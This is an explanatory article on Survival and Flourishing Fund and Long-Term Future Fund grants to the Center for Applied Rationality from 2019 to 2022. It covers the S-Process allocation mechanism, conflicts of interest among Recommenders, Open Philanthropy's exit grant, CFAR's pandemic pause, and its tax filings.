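# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to the Center for Applied Rationality

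## What CFAR and SFF were, and how SFF arrived at a grant

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that taught reasoning and decision-making techniques at residential workshops. Its leaders came to justify this work mainly by its contribution to AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications from organisations with similar concerns and recruits people to evaluate them, to help donors decide where to give. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Between 2019 and 2022, SFF and Tallinn recommended about $2.1 million for CFAR's own use and a larger sum for projects that lacked charity status and received the money through CFAR.

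### CFAR up to early 2019

CFAR came out of worries about AI, though for years it did not present itself that way. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes a 2016 New York Times article by Jennifer Kahn on how it began. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, kept finding that people dismissed the subject or struggled to think clearly about it. In 2011 Anna Salamon volunteered to work on that problem. She had been at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies those dangers, since 2008. The first event was an eight-day "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk" in May and June 2011. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The organisation incorporated in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and took its present name a year later.

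In its first years, CFAR mainly taught general reasoning to adults at workshops. Rice and Naik count seven main workshops in 2013, nine in 2014, four in 2015 and eight in 2017. Most had around 32 participants, and by July 2017 CFAR reported 909 alumni. The teaching relied on exercises, and in March 2012 the organisers offered prizes for new ones. One skill they wanted to train was "check consequentialism", roughly the habit of asking whether an action will bring about the result one wants. In "double crux", a technique for handling disagreements, two people look for a belief on which both their positions rest, so that whoever turns out to be wrong about it has reason to change sides. In planning classes, participants imagined that their plan had already failed and asked what went wrong. From 2012 there was also a summer programme for secondary school students, SPARC.

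Some of CFAR's work involved AI well before it made AI its mission. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, recommended $111,757 for a CFAR workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students". That July CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which lasted nearly three weeks.

Salamon (2016), in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, made the aim explicit on 3 December of that year. The argument went as follows. Making AI safe is a research problem, and "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." Persuading more people to endorse AI safety therefore does little. What holds the work back is the quality of thinking, individual and collective, among the fairly small number of people who do it, and CFAR should try to improve that. Salamon called this "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is the squared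 gap between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a forecast of 70% for something that happened scores 0.09. (A commenter pointed out that low Brier scores are the good ones, which makes boosting them an odd ambition.)

Salamon had in mind graduate students and researchers in AI, students in the effective altruism movement who wanted careers that do the most good, and "rationality geeks" willing to work seriously on how thinking works. A commenter on *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* (2016) quoted its promise to train a few people whom CFAR judged to be unusually well placed to do good, and asked for evidence that the trainees were. CFAR continued its ordinary workshops because, Salamon said, it valued having an independent community of people interested in rationality and still needed the workshop fees for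 part of its budget.

Some objectors argued that AI safety was so important that CFAR should stay "cause-neutral", because an explicit focus on AI would put off people it could otherwise have reached. Salamon responded to this argument in a follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016), by committing CFAR to give participants all the information they would want, including information that staff thought might lead them to the wrong conclusion, and to use no method that worked less well once people understood it. Salamon also admitted to having handled the matter badly with two colleagues, Julia Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith, who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation.

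A commenter who had attended one of the 2011 minicamps remained unconvinced, arguing that if nearly everyone at CFAR ranks AI risk first and socialises with others who do, CFAR will tend to discover and teach the methods of reasoning that favour that ranking. The commenter also complained that people working on AI risk get no feedback comparable to counting the warheads secured in work against nuclear proliferation, and that a layperson cannot check an expert's word that things are improving. Another commenter replied that people who all know one another to be committed to AI safety can more easily make plans that depend on each other than a mixed group can. That may be right, but it does not address the lack of feedback, which is just as much a problem for a donor trying to judge whether money for CFAR did any good.

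CFAR hoped to help both by improving safety researchers' reasoning, which Salamon's posts focused on, and by recruitment. In November 2017 it held a workshop for MIRI's own researchers. Its Summer Fellows Program brought promising people into contact with MIRI, and in February 2018 CFAR and MIRI began a series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which ran eight times that year, according to Rice and Naik. MIRI described the AIRCS content as a mixture of rationality material, "loosely similar to some CFAR material", and topics such as forecasting and where the technical problems of AI risk lie. Such programmes could be free to participants, so the number CFAR could run depended heavily on donations.

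CFAR also saw value in the alumni as a community. Salamon wrote of improving the "social fabric" that lets people think together, and one commenter on the follow-up post credited volunteers inspired by CFAR with helping the Future of Life Institute launch its early conference on AI safety. In September 2018 CFAR disbanded a volunteer council that dealt with disputes among alumni, citing the council's poor decisions in a case that involved allegations of sexual harassment. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, executive director since that February, apologised and accepted that CFAR might have given the council too little support and oversight.

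### SFF and its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises applications and their evaluation, and donors decide what to do with the results. It also keeps a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the holder recommends grants.

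In the early rounds, SFF's own account was one of the "Funders", the donors whose money a round allocates. SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists two Funders, Tallinn and SFF itself. A third, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, had joined by the second half of 2020. SFF's account was no longer a Funder in the first half of 2021, and a year later Tallinn was the only one. The money people loosely call SFF grants to CFAR may therefore have come from SFF, McCaleb or Tallinn, with the largest share from Tallinn.

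*SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) required applicants to be charities or to have a charity as host. SFF's tables therefore have separate columns for the organisation and the "receiving charity". CFAR appears in both, sometimes as the organisation that would spend the money and sometimes only as the charity that received it for someone else.

Andrew Critch co-founded CFAR, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped to develop its method for allocating grants. Critch was also one of six evaluators in the 2019-Q4 round, which recommended money for CFAR. SFF did not state in its announcement whether Critch helped assess CFAR's application. In a later round, evaluators declared their conflicts of interest at the start and could not direct money to applicants with whom they had a conflict.

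### The S-Process

SFF calls its method the "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process". The evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, read the applications, and a Recommender draws up a marginal value function for each one. This is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given what the applicant would already have received. In the software SFF later built, a Recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how the curve bends in between, though it can never rise. The units are arbitrary because only the comparison among a Recommender's own curves matters.

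Recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their curves. Meanwhile, the Funders draw curves for the Recommenders, which SFF's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) describes as value functions "for deferring to each Recommender". A Funder who trusts one Recommender more than another can use these curves to let that person direct more of the money.

The simulation then distributes the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in the version SFF was using by late 2021. At each step, the Funder's next $1,000 goes to the Recommender with the highest current value on the Funder's curves, and from there to the application with the highest current value on that Recommender's curves. The software then recalculates the values and repeats the step until the money runs out or nobody sees a use for more. Finally, the Funders may adjust the amounts. They may also make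 grants that the process did not recommend, or skip a recommended grant that is too troublesome to arrange. The published figures for CFAR therefore include any changes the Funders made after the simulation, and SFF's announcements do not list those changes separately.

An invented and much simplified example shows how this handles disagreement. Suppose there are two Recommenders and two applicants, CFAR and a project X, and every positive curve falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000.

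| | Money directed | Value of CFAR's first dollar | Value of X's first dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender A | $200,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Recommender B | $100,000 | 0 | 5 |

A starts with CFAR. CFAR's curve falls from 10 to 5 over the first $200,000 and only then reaches the value A gave to X's first dollar, so A gives the whole $200,000 to CFAR. B sees no value in CFAR and gives the whole $100,000 to X.

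Suppose someone had averaged the two opinions first. CFAR's first dollar would be worth 5, the average of 10 and 0, and so would X's. With identical curves, each would get $150,000 of the $300,000.

In the S-Process, B's low opinion of CFAR doesn't reduce CFAR's grant unless B changes A's mind or persuades the Funder to rely less on A. The grant does depend heavily on the Funder's weights. If A directed $100,000 and B $200,000, CFAR would get $100,000, even though neither had changed their mind about it.

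SFF says in its announcements that the system is meant to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that every Recommender is excited to fund, and that the lists do not especially represent the group's "average" opinion. A large grant to CFAR is therefore good evidence that at least one Recommender with a lot of money to direct rated it highly, unless the Funder raised the amount at the end, but it says little about what the rest of the group thought. SFF later gave averaging a small role. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean Recommender", built from an equal-weighted average of everyone's curves, which accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended. The rounds that produced CFAR's large grants did not have this feature.

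### Dissent, and what SFF publishes

In the early rounds, any one Recommender who thought a grant was a mistake could also veto the group's official endorsement of it. A veto kept the grant off the round's published list of recommendations, but the Funder could still pay it. The rule was still in force in SFF's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). CFAR is on the lists for 2019-Q4, 2020-H2 and 2021-H1, so nobody vetoed its endorsement in those rounds, though a Recommender could easily have thought little of CFAR without using the veto.

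By the first half of 2022, SFF was publicly marking dissent over grants. In SFF's announcement for that round (2022), an asterisk beside an amount means that a Recommender wished to disendorse the grant publicly, and each additional asterisk means another Recommender did too. Only one grant has an asterisk, the $100,000 to the Earth Law Center. Readers can now see that someone objected, which they could not see under the veto, but not who objected or why.

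SFF does not publish reasons for individual grants in its announcements or in the list on its website. Each row of the list gives the source of the money, the organisation, the amount, the receiving charity and the purpose. The purpose is usually "General support", which means the recipient can spend the money on any of its work. CFAR's row for 2026, for example, lists Tallinn as the source, $5,000 as the amount and "General support" as the purpose. Some Recommenders stay anonymous. Of the six in the second half of 2020, only Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad agreed to let SFF name them.

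The process allows each Recommender to share their own inputs, privately or publicly, as long as they protect the anonymity of colleagues who asked for it and respect applicants' privacy. The individuals who recommended a grant to CFAR therefore largely decided whether the reasoning behind it became public.

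## 2019 and 2020: grants as CFAR lost a major funder and paused its workshops

CFAR entered 2019 short of money. It reported income of about $2.2 million for 2018 and spending of about $2.6 million, roughly 40% of which went to buying and renovating a workshop venue in Bodega Bay, on the California coast. Half the income came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, including $800,000 for the down payment on the venue. Tallinn funded that charity's grants to organisations, so he was probably supporting CFAR before SFF existed.

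CFAR's previous winter fundraiser had brought in $759,829, a little over its target. CFAR held no fundraiser at the end of 2018 because the alumni disputes council had handled the sexual harassment allegations poorly. CFAR's staff felt it would be in poor taste to ask the community for money before they had investigated what went wrong and published a statement. Telleen-Lawton published a postmortem on 21 March 2019. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lists the same day as the payout date for a round that included $150,000 for CFAR. The LTFF pools donations for work on humanity's long-term prospects, and a small committee recommends its grants.

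### Habryka's case for CFAR

Oliver Habryka, a member of that committee, explained the grant in *April 2019* (2019), the Long-Term Future Fund's write-up of the round. Habryka was later a Recommender in two of the SFF rounds that funded CFAR, and this explanation is the fullest public case for CFAR from anyone in that position. At the time, Habryka was technically a CFAR employee, because CFAR provided operational support to LessWrong, the online forum where Habryka worked. Habryka disclosed this and reported feeling no pressure to soften criticism of CFAR, but some reluctance to speak harshly of people who worked in the same building.

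Most of the case rested on CFAR's introductory workshops. Habryka thought their main achievement was to spread shared standards of good reasoning among effective altruists and the "rationality community" around LessWrong. Double crux, for instance, had changed how people in those circles evaluated ideas and decided which projects got resources. Habryka thought these standards mattered for AI risk in particular, because the early arguments for taking it seriously were hard to test by experiment, and people who trusted only experiments would tend to dismiss them. In Habryka's view, CFAR had helped to create the audience these arguments required, one used to weighing philosophical arguments and models of technological progress. Habryka also believed that some participants, many of them already working on existential risk, had become much better at their jobs, and that CFAR had turned passive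 sympathisers into people with strong social ties to others in the field.

Habryka was much less sure that any of this would continue. Most of the early staff had left, including Galef, Critch and Duncan Sabien, and Habryka expects organisations to get a lot worse when that happens. Salamon also seemed less involved in strategy, though Habryka later added a note saying that a conversation with Salamon had made this point less certain. The remaining staff didn't seem excited by the introductory workshops, and CFAR was struggling to attract talented people. Habryka also thought the teaching had changed. The original instructors cared most about finding out what is true and passed this on in conversation, even when the classes were about personal productivity. Habryka valued this benefit most, but the newer staff seemed to care less about finding out what is true.

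Habryka recommended the money anyway, largely because CFAR might otherwise have had to dismiss much of its staff or take some other irreversible step. He also counted the AIRCS workshops with MIRI in CFAR's favour. He expected MIRI to pay for those in any case, but they needed CFAR to exist and supply instructors. The $150,000 was meant to keep CFAR from drastic measures until the next round, by which time Habryka hoped to have a firmer view of how much funding it should get. The write-up makes a reasonable case for preventing CFAR's collapse in 2019 but a weaker one for funding it in the long run, and it contains no measurements of how the workshops affected participants.

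In its next application to the LTFF, CFAR reported that 27% of the attendees at a 2019 conference on beneficial AI in Puerto Rico had been through a CFAR workshop. It also counted 24 graduates of its programmes who had later decided to work on AI safety, including 16 at MIRI and three on OpenAI's safety team. These figures are hard to interpret because CFAR sought out people who were likely to do such work anyway. CFAR claimed to have influenced the career changes of only some of the conference attendees, and it put its estimates of its influence on each of the 24 graduates in a confidential part of the application.

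Habryka again recommended $150,000 but was still confused about CFAR's long-term plans. Habryka attributed much of the difficulty to CFAR's "legibility", meaning how easily an outsider can understand and check an organisation's work. Donors to CFAR have to judge whether its staff make good decisions, which is harder to check than whether the Against Malaria Foundation handed out the bednets it promised. Habryka thought CFAR should be somewhat more legible, but not too much, because organisations that chase simple measures of success end up doing what looks good to donors. Habryka trusted CFAR's decisions but admitted that the evidence for this would probably not convince anyone else.

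Several readers were unconvinced. One asked why CFAR charged for workshops instead of putting its ideas online for free. Habryka answered that few people learn such things from text, and that even many established effective altruists had not read the basic introductions before they came to a workshop. Another reader suggested giving CFAR a few tens of thousands of dollars to write good online material and test it against the workshops in a randomised trial. This reader came to accept that getting people to read was a real obstacle, but still wanted the trial because hundreds of thousands of dollars a year were being spent on little more than speculation. Habryka offered to help with a trial and expected written material alone to have little effect. The reader's argument was stronger, because gaming is a danger when an organisation's income depends on the same measure year after year, but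 much less so in a single trial. Someone would still have needed to choose a sensible outcome to measure.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) reports that the fund recommended a $150,000 grant to CFAR but did not pay it, because a private donor had offered to give the money personally.

### SFF's first grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran four rounds in 2019 and 2020. The table shows the grants it recommended with CFAR as the receiving charity. The grant list on SFF's website includes all of them except $50,000 from Tallinn in 2019-Q4, which appears only in SFF's announcement of that round.

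| Round | For CFAR's own use | For LessWrong, through CFAR | Whole round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019-Q3 | $110,000 | $260,000 | $880,000 |
| 2019-Q4 | $200,000 | none | $2.01 million |
| 2020-H1 | none | $430,000 | $1.82 million |
| 2020-H2 | $254,000 | none | $3.625 million |

All the money in the first round came from SFF's own account. The round came before SFF's first S-Process announcement, and SFF lists the purpose of the $110,000 only as "General Support."

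In the 2019-Q4 round, CFAR received $150,000 from SFF's account and $50,000 from Tallinn, together about 10% of the round's total. Only the Longevity Research Institute ($300,000) and the AI research nonprofit Ought ($250,000) received more. CFAR got about 16% of what SFF's account gave out but less than 5% of what Tallinn gave.

Five of the six Recommenders agreed to let SFF name them, and two of the five had ties to CFAR. Critch had co-founded CFAR, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, but had left its staff years earlier. Habryka's tie was current at least as of April, when LessWrong was still administratively part of CFAR.

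SFF's announcement of that round included no conflict-of-interest rule, and the rule described earlier comes from a later round. SFF may have had a private arrangement in 2019. Under the LTFF's informal procedure at the time, a committee member noted a possible conflict beside the application, and the others decided whether that person should abstain from voting.

Critch had also set up SFF, whose own account was a Funder, and SFF did not publish who decided how far that account should rely on each Recommender. None of this shows that Critch or Habryka steered money to CFAR, and Habryka's public doubts are some evidence against uncritical support from that side. But an outsider cannot tell whether the enthusiasm behind the $200,000 came from people with no stake in CFAR.

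### Open Philanthropy's exit

CFAR resumed its winter fundraising that December. Telleen-Lawton (2019), in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, invited donations until 15 January. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* reports that CFAR raised $225,552, against a target of $200,000 and a stretch goal of $650,000. The target was far below the $740,000 CFAR had sought two years before, and it raised less than a third of what it had raised then.

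A larger loss followed in February 2020, when Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of work on AI risk, made its last grant to CFAR. It had doubted CFAR from early on. In 2016 it recommended $1,035,000 over two years but described CFAR's management and operations as "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees", and it had seen only limited improvement in the previous two years. It also worried that CFAR might attract people with no background in AI or machine learning to a field that needed that background.

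Open Philanthropy made that grant because CFAR shared its goals and seemed to have drawn talented people into work on AI risk. It gave the founding of the Future of Life Institute as a plausible example, along with the researchers MIRI had recruited through the Summer Fellows Program. The MIRI example soon became weaker, because Open Philanthropy finished an evaluation of MIRI after deciding on the grant and greatly lowered its estimate of the value of helping MIRI recruit. The value of CFAR's recruiting depends on what one thinks of the recruits' employers. This matters a great deal for CFAR's 2019 count of graduates, because two-thirds of them were at MIRI.

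Much of the 2016 money was for repairing CFAR as an organisation, including $360,000 a year for better salaries, help with operations, outsourced accounting and other things. In return, Open Philanthropy wanted CFAR to publish measures of its impact, especially career changes among alumni, and to improve its accounts, its reports to supporters and its fundraising.

By January 2018 Open Philanthropy judged that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement", and it recommended another $1,000,000 over two years. This time it would judge CFAR mainly on whether it produced adequate evidence that its programmes led people into careers that did more good. Between 2016 and 2018 Open Philanthropy also made three grants, totalling about $1.2 million, for summer programmes connected with CFAR.

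The 2020 grant was for $375,000. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would provide "approximately one year of operating support". This may have meant a year of Open Philanthropy's own general support, which had been averaging $500,000 a year. It can hardly have meant a year of all CFAR's costs, which had been roughly $1.6 million in 2018, excluding the venue.

Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving, so any explanation is a guess. The obvious one, given what it said in 2018 it would look for, is that CFAR's evidence on careers was not good enough. However, Open Philanthropy described its interest in CFAR's workshops in the same words as before, and Claire Zabel had taken over from Nick Beckstead as investigator.

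Open Philanthropy still funded other parts of the rationality community. According to Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* (2020), it recommended $300,000 for LessWrong in April, two months after the exit grant. LessWrong also received $290,000 from SFF's account, $110,000 from Tallinn and $30,000 from McCaleb in SFF's 2020-H1 round. Together, these grants made up nearly a quarter of the round and were more than any other applicant received. CFAR received the money on LessWrong's behalf and got nothing for its own work. SFF lists only successful applications, so CFAR may not have applied for funding for its own work.

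### The pause, and a grant for an organisation without workshops

The pandemic then stopped CFAR's main activity, running workshops. CFAR (2019) had reported that its total number of workshop-days had stayed roughly constant over three years and that about a third of staff time had gone to AIRCS since 2018. Almost all of this work depended on gathering people in one place for several days. In June 2020 the instructor Adam Scholl announced that CFAR was on a sabbatical. Staff were reading and trying to improve themselves in ways their usual schedule left no time for. They were considering online workshops, mentoring by video or helping other organisations, but had not decided among them. By late September CFAR was testing a coaching programme, which it hoped would help clients make progress on things they cared about and teach its staff how such progress happens.

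In its next round, SFF recommended $254,000 for CFAR's general support. SFF lists $212,000 from its own account, $23,000 from McCaleb and $19,000 from Tallinn. The total was about half of what Open Philanthropy had been providing in an average year, and about 7% of the $3.625 million round total given in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

The gap between the Funders was much wider than in 2019. CFAR received about a third of what SFF's account gave in the round and less than 1% of what Tallinn gave. This may be because SFF's account relied more heavily on a Recommender who rated CFAR highly. The Funders could also have agreed who would pay for what, in which case the split would not be evidence of Tallinn's opinion of CFAR.

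Habryka was again a Recommender, one of two whom SFF named, and SFF again published no conflict-of-interest rule with the results. Habryka's reasons from 2019 fit this grant badly because they were mostly about introductory workshops, which CFAR was no longer running, and AIRCS, which needed CFAR's instructors to attend in person. Only the argument about CFAR's survival still applied. CFAR had lost Open Philanthropy's funding and could not earn workshop fees, and if its staff had dispersed in 2020, it would have been hard to bring them back. A Recommender who expected CFAR to do good work after the pandemic could reasonably have valued the grant highly for that reason alone. SFF gave no reasons for the grant, so it is unknown whether any Recommender did.

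## 2021 and 2022: the largest grants, and money held for other projects

SFF recommended $254,000 for CFAR in late 2020, then $1,207,000 for CFAR's general support in the first half of 2021. This was more than twice what SFF had recommended for CFAR in all earlier rounds combined. It was the largest grant of the round, at about 12% of the $9.756 million total. The second largest, $1,055,000 for LessWrong, also went to CFAR, as LessWrong's host. Tallinn funded both.

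SFF's rounds had grown a lot, which accounts for part of the increase. CFAR had received about 7% of the money in the previous round, and 7% of the new total would have been roughly $680,000. Tallinn's giving to CFAR rose more sharply, from $19,000 to $1,207,000. SFF's own account had supplied most of CFAR's 2020 grant and was no longer a Funder, so Tallinn may have taken over its part. If so, the $19,000 is poor evidence of what Tallinn thought of CFAR in 2020.

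CFAR got nothing for its own work in the next two rounds. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists CFAR only as the host of Lightcone Infrastructure, formerly the LessWrong team. Lightcone got $380,000 from Tallinn and $500,000 from a new Funder, the Casey and Family Foundation. CFAR does not appear in SFF's list for the first half of 2022. It may not have applied for funding for its own work in either round.

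CFAR's last large grant came in the second half of 2022. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $450,000 for CFAR, 4.5% of the round. CFAR was also to receive $1,000,000 for Lightcone, $140,000 for the Rationality Meetups project and $25,000 for Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher. The table lists these rounds with the earlier ones, using SFF's published round totals.

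| Round | For CFAR's own use | For hosted projects, through CFAR | Whole round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019-Q3 | $110,000 | $260,000 | $880,000 |
| 2019-Q4 | $200,000 | none | $2.01 million |
| 2020-H1 | none | $430,000 | $1.82 million |
| 2020-H2 | $254,000 | none | $3.625 million |
| 2021-H1 | $1,207,000 | $1,055,000 | $9.756 million |
| 2021-H2 | none | $880,000 | $9.609 million |
| 2022-H1 | none | none | $8.063 million |
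| 2022-H2 | $450,000 | $1,165,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $2,221,000 | $3,790,000 | $45.8 million |

These grants total about $6.0 million for CFAR when added up by receiving charity, 2.7 times what SFF recommended for CFAR's own use. The own-use total is $2,171,000 without the $50,000 missing from the list on SFF's website.

These figures are all recommendations, and amounts sometimes changed afterwards. For example, Longview Philanthropy is listed at $200,000 in the announcement for the second half of 2022 but at $150,000 in the list on the website. CFAR's figures for 2021 and 2022 are the same in the announcements and the website list.

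Some of the hosted projects received awards before the 2022-H2 round ended. SFF calls these "Speculation Grants" and normally deducts them from the final recommendation. They covered $400,000 of Lightcone's $1 million, $13,680 of Van Nostrand's grant and all of the Rationality Meetups grant. CFAR's own $450,000 did not include a Speculation Grant.

### Lightcone, and Habryka's two roles

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and Recommender in the round for the second half of 2021, expected additional money for Lightcone to go mainly to its newer plan rather than its online forum. Lightcone wanted to give people doing important work, chiefly on AI safety, a good office with meals, help with practical chores and chances to meet one another. Mowshowitz found this compelling because small inconveniences can take up much of a capable person's time. The case for Lightcone therefore had little to do with whether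 CFAR's workshops taught people to reason better.

Habryka led the LessWrong team and was a named Recommender in both 2021 rounds. Those rounds produced $1,935,000 for the team, as well as the $1,207,000 for CFAR, its legal host. SFF's announcements contain no conflict-of-interest rule for either round.

The rule against Recommenders funding applicants with whom they had a conflict did apply in the second. According to Mowshowitz, the group voted on declared conflicts at its first meeting, and a Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion. The group excluded Mowshowitz, who wrote on LessWrong and was a close friend of a member of its team, from decisions on Lightcone. Mowshowitz thought the exclusion had cost Lightcone a fair amount of money. Mowshowitz did not report how the group treated Habryka, but since it excluded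 a friend of the team, it is very unlikely to have let Habryka, the team's leader, fund Lightcone.

It is less clear what happened in the first half of 2021, when CFAR received its largest grant. SFF did not publish a rule for that period, though the same one may have applied. Even under that rule, the group would have had to decide whether leading LessWrong gave Habryka a conflict of interest over CFAR's own application. It should have counted as a conflict, since LessWrong and CFAR shared a legal identity and a set of accounts. CFAR's filings for 2023 in ProPublica's *Nonprofit Explorer*, a database of charities' tax returns, list Habryka as a "team lead" with a salary of $151,341.

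Excluding a Recommender also gives only partial protection in the S-Process. Suppose Habryka and another Recommender both want to fund some other applicant, and the second Recommender also likes Lightcone. If Habryka funds that applicant, the second Recommender has more money left for Lightcone. Mowshowitz saw that Recommenders could exploit such interactions, but thought that everyone in the round had tried hard not to. SFF had a close tie to another applicant as well. In the first round of 2021, it also recommended $898,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, by Critch, who had set up SFF.

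### How Recommenders arrived at large sums

Mowshowitz's long public account of the second 2021 round mentions CFAR only as Lightcone's host and does not assess CFAR's own work. Mowshowitz did not say whether CFAR had applied for a grant of its own. CFAR's filings list Mowshowitz as a board member for 2022 and 2023. The account does not explain the $1,207,000, which came from an earlier round, but it describes how a group with a similar budget decided on grants of that size months later.

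According to Mowshowitz, any one Recommender in charge of that round's whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it for lack of good enough applications. An applicant therefore mostly had to persuade one Recommender that funding it was better than saving the money for later. The amount it received then depended heavily on how much it could credibly claim to need.

The shape of the curves explains why. Suppose one applicant could use at most $400,000 and another $1 million. A Recommender values the first dollar to each at 10 and draws each curve as a straight line that reaches zero at the applicant's maximum. If funding stops when the next dollar is worth 5, the first applicant gets $200,000 and the second $500,000, even though the Recommender thinks equally well of both. Recommenders could bend the curves to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they had not corrected nearly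 enough.

The Recommenders were also short of time. They held several long meetings and spent many hours reading applications, but they investigated only some of the organisations. Usually one person did the investigating, for a few hours at most. They relied heavily on impressions they already had. Mowshowitz thought that some grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more were based on very little research.

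If the first round of 2021 worked in a similar way, CFAR's $1,207,000 is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks. One Recommender who knew CFAR well, thought it worth funding and believed it could use a couple of million dollars might have been enough to secure the grant. But Habryka is the only person SFF named as a Recommender in both rounds. The others it named in the first were Katja Grace, Adam Marblestone and Ben Hoskin, who also reviewed AI safety organisations. Mowshowitz also considered the later applicants weak, and the earlier ones may have been stronger. CFAR received more than anyone else in its round, which is hard to explain by a large request alone.

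The Recommenders in the second 2021 round gave up their right to veto the group's endorsement of a grant. Mowshowitz and others had objected that anyone who did not use their veto would seem to approve of the grant. No Recommender publicly disendorsed CFAR's $450,000 grant in 2022 or any other grant in that round.

### What CFAR did in 2021 and 2022

CFAR had still not resumed its regular workshops when it received its largest grant. *2022 Czech Workshops* (Kingsley, 2025), a post on CFAR's website, describes four workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022 as CFAR's first "mainline" ones since the COVID lockdowns. This is consistent with CFAR's invitation from the time, *Applications are open for CFAR workshops in Prague this fall*, which told applicants that nearly three years had passed since its last workshop.

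John Steidley and Irena Kotíková organised the workshops, which took place in a village about 90 minutes from Prague. The first began on 29 September. Participants saw some of CFAR's classic material along with ideas it had been working on since 2020. CFAR had previously started from people's problems, which it called "bugs", but now began by asking what they wanted and how they could move towards it. It also planned to cover the limits of improved productivity and how to approach uncertainty. Kingsley called the workshops "somewhat experimental" but successful, and said they had helped CFAR work out where to take its programmes.

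The CFAR series overlapped with the Prague Fall Season, a programme that the Czech organisation Epistea ran for more than 300 international visitors. *Announcing the Prague Fall Season 2023 and the Epistea Residency Program* (2023) lists the series among the events through which Epistea had supported these visitors, so Epistea may have paid some of the costs.

CFAR later described this period, in *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, as "about five years of hibernation". The description was loose, given the four workshops in Czechia and the research CFAR reported in its tax filings. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2021 gave its mission as research into "individual, collective, and artificial cognition". CFAR wanted to find ideas for aligning AI and for improving human reasoning, and to test whether ideas from one area worked in the other. It also reported retreats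 at which staff and guests spent one or two weeks on questions such as the nature of intelligence.

This describes CFAR as a legal entity, including LessWrong, and is not a plan for the $1,207,000. It still comes closer to explaining what the money was for than anything in SFF's lists, where that grant and the $450,000 appear only as general support.

### CFAR's accounts

CFAR's tax returns cover all the projects it hosted, so its own finances are hard to make out.

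| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | $2.32 million | $4.53 million | $11.65 million |
| Part of income from programme fees | $484,000 | $26,000 | $27,000 |
| Spending | $1.97 million | $3.69 million | $10.16 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $2.41 million | $3.25 million | $4.73 million |

Donations to CFAR rose from $1.6 million in 2020 to $4.4 million in 2021. In its two 2021 rounds, SFF recommended $3.14 million with CFAR as the receiving charity, so the donations were large enough to include all of it. This is consistent with the Funders having paid, but does not prove that they did, because the public return does not identify donors.

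In 2022, CFAR reported $11.1 million in donations, most of it for Lightcone. The second 2021 round and the second 2022 round would account for less than a quarter of this, even if all the money from both arrived that year. CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists costs of $8.97 million for the Lightcone project and $957,000 for "main workshops & research". That year CFAR also bought the Rose Garden Inn to expand its research centre, and its liabilities rose from $1.2 million to $21.4 million. By then, CFAR's total income and assets mostly reflected Lightcone.

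The 2021 figures are less clear. CFAR reported $2.41 million for a category that combined its own research with LessWrong, a related forum for AI alignment research, and the office. It reported another $810,000 for "main workshops", which is surprising because it held no regular workshops that year. This may include smaller events, the development of new material or the cost of the venue. Across the whole organisation, spending on salaries and benefits fell from $1.01 million to $897,000 that year, while other operating costs nearly quadrupled to $2.73 million, so CFAR's overall growth did not come from hiring more instructors.

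The two grants for CFAR's own use came to $1,657,000. CFAR attributed $1,767,000 in expenses to workshops in 2021 and to workshops and research in 2022, so the grants could have paid for about 94% of that work. This comparison is rough because it omits administration and CFAR's own research in 2021, and CFAR may have saved part of the money. But participants' fees had almost disappeared, and Tallinn was probably paying for much of CFAR's own work in these years.

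At the end of 2021, CFAR also held $2.75 million in cash and savings. Donors had restricted about $821,000 of its net assets to particular purposes. Some of the rest of its net assets was in property, and some may have been meant for LessWrong. The Recommenders who considered CFAR's application in late 2022 could not have worked out from the 2021 return how much CFAR was free to spend on itself, though CFAR may have told them.

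### Grants after 2022

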